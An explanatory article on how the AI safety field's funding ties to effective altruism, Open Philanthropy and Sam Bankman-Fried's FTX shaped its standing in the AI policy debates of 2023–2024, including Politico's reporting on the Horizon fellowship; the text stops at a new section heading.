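# Effective altruism, FTX and the OpenAI board crisis: what AI safety's early ties cost it in the policy debates of 2023–2024

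## What had the AI safety field built before 2023, and how was it tied to effective altruism?

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, charities and policy groups working to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its oldest organisation dates from 2000. For much of its history, the field relied on effective altruism (EA) for donors, recruits and many of its arguments. EA is a movement, begun around 2009, whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. When governments turned their attention to AI in 2023, opponents of the field's proposals used these ties to attack it. Two events strengthened the attack. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022. A year later, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman,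 who returned within days.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism grew out of an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. He held that just as we should ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we should give up larger comforts to save lives in foreign countries, because distance makes no moral difference. An AFP history of the movement, published in The Standard in October 2026, traces the idea from Singer to donors who wanted their money to do as much good as possible. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good particular charities achieve. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The term "effective altruism" came into prominent use in 2013,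 according to Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016).

In a 2024 survey by effective altruism's online forum, respondents' average age was 32.4 and 70% leaned left (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

EA's main causes were, and remain, global poverty, the suffering of farmed animals, and global catastrophe. The third owes its place largely to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority today. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), written for general readers, MacAskill argued that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present actions can change how their lives go.

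An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On longtermist premises, even a small cut in such a risk has enormous value. If a trillion people will live provided humanity survives, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in his essay *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian should above all minimise existential risk.

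If the stakes are large enough, this arithmetic favors any scheme with a tiny chance of success over a proven one, however thin the evidence for the scheme. This problem is called Pascal's mugging, and for some years Karnofsky thought it was his main disagreement with people who wanted him to fund work on AI. He later decided that the senior researchers in the area did not reason this way. They generally claimed probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the scenarios they feared, and gave positive arguments for those figures. If that is right, someone can reject longtermism and still worry about AI, because a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within a lifetime matters even without counting future generations. The dispute is then about whether the probabilities are well supported.

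### How AI became one of the movement's causes

The concern came from rationalism, a neighbouring movement that grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. His organisation, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute.

Karnofsky is the best source on how the idea moved from there into large-scale philanthropy, because he started as a sceptic and later ran the grants. He met Yudkowsky's supporters in 2007 and found them interesting but unpersuasive. No one with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he took the silence of computer scientists as a sign that strong counterarguments existed. In 2012 he published his best guess at one. He suggested that future AI might work as a tool that answers questions, and that the case for danger depended mainly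 on assuming an agent that pursues its own goals.

Karnofsky changed his mind mostly because those counterarguments never appeared. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and came to think that their colleagues had not considered the matter or were afraid of looking unserious. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the worry. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, and no critic used the tool argument. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

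This inference is reasonable but vulnerable. The lack of a good rebuttal shows that specialists had not engaged, not that the fear is correct, and anyone who treats the most devoted thinkers on a subject as the best guides to it will tend to find that the subject matters. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky listed among his reservations that he might be in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and effective altruists. He had tried to correct for this by asking 35 AI researchers outside his circle for a conversation, with special effort to reach sceptics. He spoke with 25 and met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. A few prominent researchers he thought likely to be hostile declined to talk.

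In the 2016 essay, Karnofsky announced that AI would become a major priority for Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), the grant-maker he led, which had grown out of GiveWell. Its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, which would bring a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years. He thought a catastrophic accident was unlikely overall but serious enough to plan for. He wrote that only a few organisations worked on the risk, and that "most of these organizations are connected to the effective altruism community."

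He also opposed regulating AI at that time. He wrote that government action would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, and that paying people to discuss the misuse of AI might bring about such action too early. This does not match the later picture of a donor who had built a network to push for the licensing of AI companies. His views may have changed over the next seven years, and several people in the network did favour licensing by 2023.

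### Donors and organisations

Open Philanthropy became by far the most important source of money. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes AI safety as "a one-donor field" until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. By May 2024 Open Philanthropy counted more than 240 grants in its programme on AI risk. The table lists the main groups that it and others funded before 2023. The sums come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, including *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, and from a Politico investigation (2023), *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

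| Organisation | Role | Donors and links |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley | Technical research on keeping very capable AI under control | $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy over three years, awarded October 2017 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Academic study of existential risk, led by Bostrom | Open Philanthropy grantee |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Research on AI policy; began inside the Future of Humanity Institute | Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, was an affiliate before she joined CSET |
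| Future of Life Institute | Conferences, open letters and research grants | Elon Musk paid for most of its first AI grant programme, in 2015; Open Philanthropy contributed |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | Policy analysis for the US government, chiefly on security | About $102 million from Open Philanthropy in three grants, 2019–2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research and public advocacy on catastrophic AI risk | $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, late 2022 |

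CSET was the largest of these bets and the one closest to power. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* announced $55 million over five years to launch the center. Two more grants followed in 2021, one of $8 million in January and one in August that Open Philanthropy lists at $38.92 million, though Politico and CSET itself give $42 million for that year's increase. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. By comparison, the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant, for work on AI and cybersecurity, was $2 million in November 2019, so Politico's statement that Open Philanthropy funded CSET "almost entirely" looks fair.

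The money paid for an institution that was ordinary in form but unusual in scale. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. His team included a former CIA officer, a former judge of the armed forces' court of appeals and several cybersecurity scholars. The centre aimed to write reports that officials would read and to train people for government posts. By 2021 it had more than fifty full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports, and its former employees worked at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. Matheny went to the White House and then to the think tank RAND.

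Open Philanthropy publicly explained why it funded CSET. It expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and thought officials should have good advice when that happened. It believed that American security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents. It also admitted that CSET might draw "premature regulatory attention" to AI. Its reasons reflected its own view of the world, though much of CSET's research had little to do with extinction. They do not establish whether CSET's staff felt any pressure to share that view. CSET's spokeswoman told Politico that the centre kept complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

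Smaller grants also aimed to put knowledgeable people where decisions would be made. Open Philanthropy funded a fellowship that became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places specialists in congressional offices and agencies. In 2022 the field gained a second major funder, the FTX Future Fund, financed by Bankman-Fried's fortune.

### Ties to the companies

Open Philanthropy had closer ties with AI companies than it had at Georgetown. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. According to *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from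 this partnership than from what the money paid for. It reasoned that a laboratory at the front of the research could do more for safety than a group that only studied risk, and that OpenAI might become an extraordinarily important organisation.

On that last point the donor was right, which is part of why the grant looks so different in retrospect. Effective altruists have disagreed about whether it helped create the company that set off the race. In an online exchange titled *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a participant who had reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". More likely, the laboratory would have had to raise other money sooner. Another participant replied that the question was whether OpenAI would have reached, before its money ran out, the success that later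 persuaded Microsoft to invest a billion dollars, which nobody can know.

The same grant page ends by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, the decision-maker. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Elsewhere on the page, Open Philanthropy says it judged OpenAI to be one of the two best laboratories for its purpose "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors." It does not say which advisers, and it also consulted other organisations and laboratories. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing these ties itself, but from August 2017 it generally stopped attaching such disclosures to its grants and removed most of the old ones from its website.

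Politico reported that Altman also led a $50 million investment in 2016 in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz co-founded and ran. By 2023, Asana and OpenAI shared a director, Adam D'Angelo.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and in 2021 founded Anthropic, a rival that presents itself as a safety company. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. Moskovitz's stake was a personal investment, not a grant, and he told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. Anthropic reported that Bankman-Fried led its next round, of $580 million.

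By October 2023 there were more connections, including several at Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grants for Open Philanthropy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. A spokesman said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Matheny, by then chief executive of RAND, had joined the trust that Anthropic created to protect its public purpose. Karnofsky had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and had once been roommates with Dario Amodei, its chief executive.

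### Money, belief and acquaintance

These connections are of three kinds, and each supports a different complaint. Critics of the network tend to treat them as one, and so do some of its defenders.

Funding is the easiest tie to document. A large grant gives a grantee a motive to shape its findings to please the donor, but does not show that it did so. Evidence on that question includes the conditions attached to grants, the share of a grantee's budget that one donor supplies, and cases where a grantee contradicted its funder.

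Belief is harder to pin down, because plenty of people fear an AI catastrophe without belonging to EA, and plenty of effective altruists give to malaria charities and think little about AI. The complaint is that shared beliefs bias what gets studied, and it would stand even if no grants had been made. The most careful version from outside the movement is the paper *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which describes how overlapping circles interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk merged into one community. According to the paper, web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold that community together and reinforce one another. A student might join a campus reading group, take a job building language models and spend the evenings on the community's forum. The paper is persuasive about how people come to think alike, but it leaves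 open whether their beliefs are true.

Acquaintance covers friendship, marriage, shared houses and former jobs. It bears on conflicts of interest, such as whether someone without the connection would have got the same grant or board seat. Belief and friendship also reinforce each other. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who came to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute, handled the MIRI grant and later ran the FTX Future Fund. Karnofsky, who is hardly a neutral judge of the question, concluded that his changing social circle had influenced his views, though only in a minor way.

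The OpenAI grant of 2017 combined all three. Open Philanthropy supplied the overwhelming share of CSET's money, but belief in EA varied from person to person there. Open Philanthropy said only that Matheny "broadly" shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the cost. Schmidt invested in Anthropic with no evident attachment to EA, and critics in Washington treated the network of experts he funded as a separate matter.

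People with ties to effective altruism do not always accept the label. The clearest refusal comes from Dario Amodei, who has some of the closest connections to the movement but says he is not part of it, as AFP noted in The Standard. One can believe him about his convictions and still count his brother-in-law, his early investors and a member of his board as connections worth disclosing. CSET's reply to Politico addressed its independence from its donor, which is a question about money. Convictions, connections and funding are separate matters, and a denial about one is little evidence about the other two. Much of the argument of 2023 and 2024 consisted of people answering a charge of one kind with a denial of another.

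### The policy surge

Until late 2022, few people outside the field had reason to care about this. Over the next two years, government attention to AI rose rapidly, and the groups in the table were among the few with staff and proposals ready. The main dates are listed below.

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, less than three weeks after FTX files for bankruptcy.
- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for at least six months.
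- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign it.
- **13 September 2023:** Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, holds the first of his AI Insight Forums, where senators meet technology executives and researchers behind closed doors.
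- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI, which among other things requires developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each announce an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced models and study their risks.
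- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman.
- **7 February 2024:** State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it on 29 September.

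## What did the FTX collapse cost the AI safety field?

Sam Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX two years later. Customers deposit money and coins with an exchange, trade with one another, and pay it a fee on each trade. By 2022 FTX was valued at $32 billion, and Gamboa (2022) reported an estimate that Bankman-Fried himself was worth $24 billion early that year.

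Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist before he was rich. While he worked at Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, he gave about half his salary to charity, mostly to animal causes. Effective altruists use the term "earning to give" for taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. Alameda at first required its employees to donate at least half their salaries, and FTX set aside 1% of its trading fees for its foundation. Nobody had ever earned to give on this scale, and parts of the movement promoted him heavily. Admiring articles mentioned that he slept on a beanbag and drove a Toyota Corolla, though he lived in one of the most expensive properties in the Bahamas.

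FTX failed in about ten days. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article in a newsletter on the AI industry, the collapse began when the news site CoinDesk reported on a possible conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda. Customers asked for their money back, but FTX could not pay because it had spent, invested or given away much of what they had deposited. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in December.

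The criminal case overlapped with the surge in AI policymaking. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy on 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024, seven weeks after Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California.

### Money

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that it planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million. Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) put the final total above $190 million and noted that the fund was expected to supply as much as 40% of all longtermist grants from effective altruists that year.

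AI received a smaller share of the money than the later controversy might suggest. By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, more than any other area, but only about $20 million. Biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million, and effective altruism $34 million.

The fund gave more than a hundred people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and typically approved their choices within 72 hours. They made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants, at an average of a little under $200,000 each. The fund did not publish their names. The scheme let money reach small projects quickly, and small projects are the least able to cope when a promised payment does not arrive.

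The New York Times counted more than $530 million that FTX and its associates had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations, a figure that *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* repeated. But $500 million of this bought shares in Anthropic. That leaves about $30 million for everyone else, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to stop AI systems from acting against human interests. Open Philanthropy had already committed more than three times that $30 million to CSET alone.

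The field probably lost more in grants the fund had not yet promised than in those it had. About 15% of the fund's early spending went to AI. If it had reached its most ambitious target of $1 billion a year and kept to that share, AI work would have received about $150 million a year. That is an upper limit, since the fund never came close to that pace and Bankman-Fried's wealth was largely fictitious. Still, people were starting organisations and choosing careers in 2022 on the assumption that money would be plentiful.

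The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their statement that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that it would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. William MacAskill was one of the five signatories.

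Groups that had already received their money worried instead that they might have to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, the managers of a failed company can often recover payments it made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. They generally need to show only that the company was insolvent and got nothing of comparable value in return, and a charity gives its donor nothing of comparable value. Every Future Fund grant was made within those two years.

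The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, the legal umbrella for several of the movement's central organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, Giving What We Can and the careers service 80,000 Hours. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its British and American charities had together paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Some of the money came from other donors, who had agreed to this use. Effective Ventures also announced that it would break up over the next year or two and let its projects become independent, partly because the collapse had exposed the drawbacks of housing so many of them in one legal structure.

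The FTX estate's interest in the Center for AI Safety bore more directly on AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena on 25 October and had traced at least $6.5 million in transfers from FTX to the centre in 2022. This was more than Open Philanthropy granted the centre late that year. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that the payments ran from May to September. The estate's lawyers told the court that the centre had rejected their requests for information.

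The estate was investigating transfers out of the company in general, and a subpoena of this kind is not an accusation against the recipient. But the motion came five months after the centre published its statement on extinction, five days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and during Bankman-Fried's trial.

Anthropic did not face the same problem because FTX had bought a stake in the company, which the FTX estate could sell. The estate sold it during 2024, and the proceeds helped repay FTX's customers. The sale ended the financial tie, but people have kept bringing up Bankman-Fried's investment long afterward.

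### Trust inside the movement

In December 2022 the research group Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed 1,312 effective altruists about the crisis. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents rated their satisfaction with the movement 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* gives these further answers:

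| Statement about the FTX crisis | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| It raised concerns about the movement's central organisations | 58% |
| It raised concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| It raised concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| It raised concerns about effective altruism's principles | 25% |
| The community had responded well so far | 47% |
| The respondent was less likely to associate publicly with the movement | 38% |
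| The respondent had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures | 31% |

Respondents were much more likely to doubt the movement's institutions than its ideas, and 66% disagreed that the crisis had given them concerns about its principles. Those who prioritised longtermist causes, including AI, were less worried on all four questions about concerns. They may have thought that fraud at a crypto exchange had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and they may also have been closer to the movement's organisations and more inclined to defend them. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that it also missed anyone who had left in disgust, and people who were especially upset may have been more likely to respond.

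Average satisfaction did not recover over the following year. It was 7.26 in 2020, 6.99 just after the collapse, and 6.77 among the 398 people who answered a follow-up survey in December 2023 and early January 2024. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, 4% named the events at OpenAI, and 22% disliked how the movement ranked its causes. Of more political relevance, 31% had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while continuing to promote its projects or ideas.

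The loss of trust in leaders went back to 2018, when a group of Alameda's staff, many of them effective altruists, walked out within months of its founding. People argued publicly over what the departing staff had told others, in the comments below the Future Fund's resignation statement. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at the firm, wrote that staff had complained of extreme risks, large losses and a failure to keep investors' money separate from the firm's own. A former employee agreed about the risk but thought other parts of the account were inaccurate, and denied any "elaborate conspiracy". Another had heard that someone took the complaints to leaders of the movement, but he had not been part of those conversations.

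One commenter's organisation, Lightcone, had taken Future Fund money. He wrote that almost everyone he had spoken to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people, but that none of them expected a large fraud. He had accepted the grant because he thought it acceptable to take money from people of bad character if they gave it openly and willingly, and because it left better donors with more to spend elsewhere. This position is coherent, but it assumes that the donor's reputation will not affect the recipient's, and in Washington it did.

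Effective Ventures commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews and a review of tens of thousands of messages and documents, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. This finding is compatible with what the former employees wrote, since they had warned about Bankman-Fried's character and his handling of money. Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. It withheld the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege, so outsiders could not judge how much the movement's leaders had heard and what they did about it.

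### Political standing

Bankman-Fried was also a major political donor, giving $5.2 million in 2020 to a committee supporting Joe Biden. Political giving by FTX and its executives eventually came to about $93 million, according to Fortune (2023). Some of it allegedly went through "straw donors", who illegally pass on another person's money under their own names. The original indictment therefore included a campaign-finance charge, but prosecutors later dropped it and the jury did not rule on it. In February 2023 the FTX estate asked politicians and political committees to return what they had received and reserved the right to sue those who refused. This gave members of Congress a practical reason to keep their distance from him just as they were becoming interested in AI.

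Bankman-Fried's main cause in Washington was pandemic prevention. His brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress to spend more on it. The closest link to AI was a 2022 congressional race in Oregon, where a political committee he financed spent heavily on Carrick Flynn, who lost the Democratic primary. Flynn campaigned on pandemic prevention but had earlier worked on AI policy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. None of this was a campaign for AI regulation, but critics could later point out that a rich effective altruist who was convicted of fraud had spent a lot of money to bring the movement's priorities into government.

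Writers on AI quickly connected the FTX collapse to AI safety. A month after the bankruptcy, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded an institute that studies the harms AI does today, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* in Wired (Gebru, 2022). She began with the scrutiny that Bankman-Fried had brought on the movement, then argued that the same ideology was driving AI research and fuelling a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Her argument about AI does not depend on FTX, and someone could have made it a year earlier, but the scandal gave it a topical opening and an audience that had just heard of effective altruism for the first time.

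By the time OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the press routinely introduced effective altruism by mentioning Sam Bankman-Fried. The Wall Street Journal described the crisis as a second blow to the movement within weeks of its most prominent backer's conviction. A Bloomberg explainer on the movement and AI listed Bankman-Fried with Peter Thiel and Elon Musk as believers who had taken up AI safety, and mentioned his fraud conviction in the same sentence. Semafor began its list of the movement's recent misfortunes with him. A reader new to AI safety would have learned from any of these articles that a convicted fraudster had been one of its patrons.

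It is harder to say how much this affected opinion. More than a year after the collapse, one member of the movement's forum searched Twitter for "effective altruism" and found the first mention of FTX in the 36th post. Another sorted the results differently and found three mentions in the first ten posts. Neither search is a reliable measurement, and mentions are a poor guide to what people think.

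The link to FTX has lasted. In September 2026 the conservative commentator David Strom was still using it against Anthropic. *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) called the company's allies in AI safety a "clan" whose claims to independence were invented. Strom's evidence included the Anthropic funding round that Bankman-Fried had led and the fact that both Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei had asked for regulation of their own industries. The investment is real, but the FTX estate had sold the shares two years earlier, and an old investment does not show that anyone in the field now answers to the investor. Bankman-Fried's motives in crypto are also weak evidence that AI companies want rules for their own benefit.

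### The claim that FTX discredited AI safety itself

Concern about AI gained ground faster in the year after the collapse than ever before, which suggests that the collapse did not discredit it. Six months after the bankruptcy, leading figures in the industry signed the statement on extinction risk, which a recipient of FTX money had written and published. Within a year, Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes, and government funding for the field was overtaking philanthropic funding.

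This evidence is good but has limits. ChatGPT would have drawn governments' attention to AI even if FTX had not collapsed, and nobody can know how the field would have fared in 2023 without the collapse. The statement on extinction is also an imperfect test, because the press did not report the estate's inquiry into the Center for AI Safety until October, and those who signed in May may not have known who the center's donors were. Still, any damage was too small to stop the field from expanding greatly.

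Effective altruism itself did worse. New pledges to Giving What We Can were about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022. Donations through EA Funds, which pools money from smaller donors, were 35% lower in the first eight months of 2023 than in the same period of 2022. Both figures exaggerate the effect of FTX. Publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had lifted pledges in 2022. Donations to EA Funds were also down 66% on 2021, so they had already fallen by almost half between 2021 and 2022, before FTX failed. Even so, interest in joining the movement was falling while interest in AI safety, its most controversial cause, was rising. Officials and executives in 2023 evidently did not equate the two.

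A more philosophical version of the charge is that Bankman-Fried's gambling and the fear of AI catastrophe come from the same style of reasoning. A former Alameda employee recalled him saying publicly that he had bet the whole firm on FTX while giving it less than a 20% chance of success. Suppose a donor can either keep $1 billion or take a one-in-five chance of $10 billion and otherwise get nothing. The bet is worth $2 billion on average. Someone who wanted the money for himself would sensibly refuse, because the first billion would improve his life far more than the next nine, but a donor who believes each additional dollar does about as much good as the last should accept.

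A commenter on the movement's forum pointed out that this wrongly treats zero as the worst outcome, when a failed bet can also hurt other people. If failure does $2 billion of harm to customers and to the causes the donor supports, the bet is worth 0.2 × $10 billion − 0.8 × $2 billion, or $0.4 billion, which is less than the guaranteed $1 billion. Longtermists make the same kind of calculation, and where it led Bankman-Fried is a reason to check their sums carefully.

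But the resemblance does not count against AI safety in particular. Its advocates warn that companies are risking irreversible loss on everyone's behalf for a large possible gain, and one could object to Bankman-Fried's bet on much the same grounds. Karnofsky also judged that the field's senior researchers did not rest their case on tiny probabilities. It is unclear whether Bankman-Fried took the philosophy seriously. One person who worked with him at Alameda thought he was more interested in power than in doing good, but advised others to put hardly any weight on that impression.

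The collapse did more damage by casting doubt on the field's judgement. Part of the field's appeal to governments was that its members had thought harder than others about unlikely disasters, but some of those people had missed, or failed to pass on, warnings about their own largest new donor. They could still be right about AI, where the relevant evidence is technical, but officials have a fair reason to ask for that evidence instead of relying on the field's reputation for foresight.

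The collapse also changed who funded the field. For most of 2022, AI safety had appeared to be gaining a second major donor in the FTX Future Fund, which had different staff from Open Philanthropy and chose grants differently. Skoglund and Jona (2023) described several new grant-makers by October 2023, but also gaps in funding. None of them replaced the Future Fund, so private money for AI safety again came mainly from Open Philanthropy. Also in October 2023, Politico published its investigation of the advisers whom Open Philanthropy's money had helped place in Washington.

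## What did reporters find about the network in Washington?

The Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon spent months in 2023 investigating the funding behind the debate over AI rules, and published two long articles. The first, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, appeared on 13 October, seventeen days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The second, published in mid-December, dealt with the order itself. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy funded people who shared its fear of an AI catastrophe, and that those people obtained posts or contacts in government and used them to shape rules.

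Bordelon documented the money and the access thoroughly. He also reported that RAND helped draft part of the executive order, and RAND disputed only how much it had contributed. He had far less evidence that the money changed anyone's views or that the fellows in Congress wrote any law.

### The Horizon fellowship

The first investigation was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to work in Washington. Fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, find a host organisation, and work there full-time for a year or two. Most earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and recent graduates earned $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

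Open Philanthropy started the fellowship programme under its own name. It invited applications in 2021 and in January 2022 recommended $2,869,940 for the first group. Its grant page lists fifteen fellows, of whom ten went to think tanks and similar bodies, three to executive agencies and two to the Senate. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme, had helped launch CSET and had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. He then turned the fellowship into a separate non-profit.

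By October 2023 the fellows were closer to the people writing AI law. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Chuck Schumer relied on to lead his work on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow, though Young's worked on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing scheme for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two committees involved in AI rules. Photographs show at least two fellows at the closed AI Insight Forum in September.

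Bordelon wrote that fellows on Capitol Hill appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills. His evidence was where they sat and a general job description. In its original call for applicants, Open Philanthropy had listed "drafting legislation" among the usual duties of a congressional fellow. He did not identify a bill or clause that a fellow had written, and most of the offices played down the fellows' part:

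- Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan, but said the senator made his own decisions.
- Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides.
- Young's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy.
- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research.
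- Rounds's office did not reply.

Offices have an obvious interest in saying this. Still, the claim that fellows shaped AI bills in 2023 is an inference from the jobs they held. It is a reasonable inference, since junior staff do much of the drafting in Congress.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2023), described Open Philanthropy as "covertly" wielding influence. The word is too strong for the placements themselves, because Bordelon found several of them in biographies on Horizon's own website. Lazzaro also compared the fellowship with ordinary lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million in 2022. That is about 24 times the fellowship's first grant, although a fellow in a senator's office may achieve more per dollar than a lobbyist.

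Horizon and Open Philanthropy both stressed their separation. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon's founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to the grant-maker, which "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows" even then. This can be true only in a narrow sense, because Open Philanthropy had promised in its call for applicants to evaluate applications, train the successful candidates and introduce them to hiring managers. The consultants presumably did this work, but they did it for Open Philanthropy.

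Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had always run the project independently. He said Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that Open Philanthropy was meant to become one of several funders. The Chronicle's editors listed two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

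In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body, so the gift could have covered more than four years at that rate. Zwetsloot's rule against donors with policy goals may well have held, but Horizon still depended heavily on money from the couple behind Open Philanthropy.

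### Whether the money selected for belief

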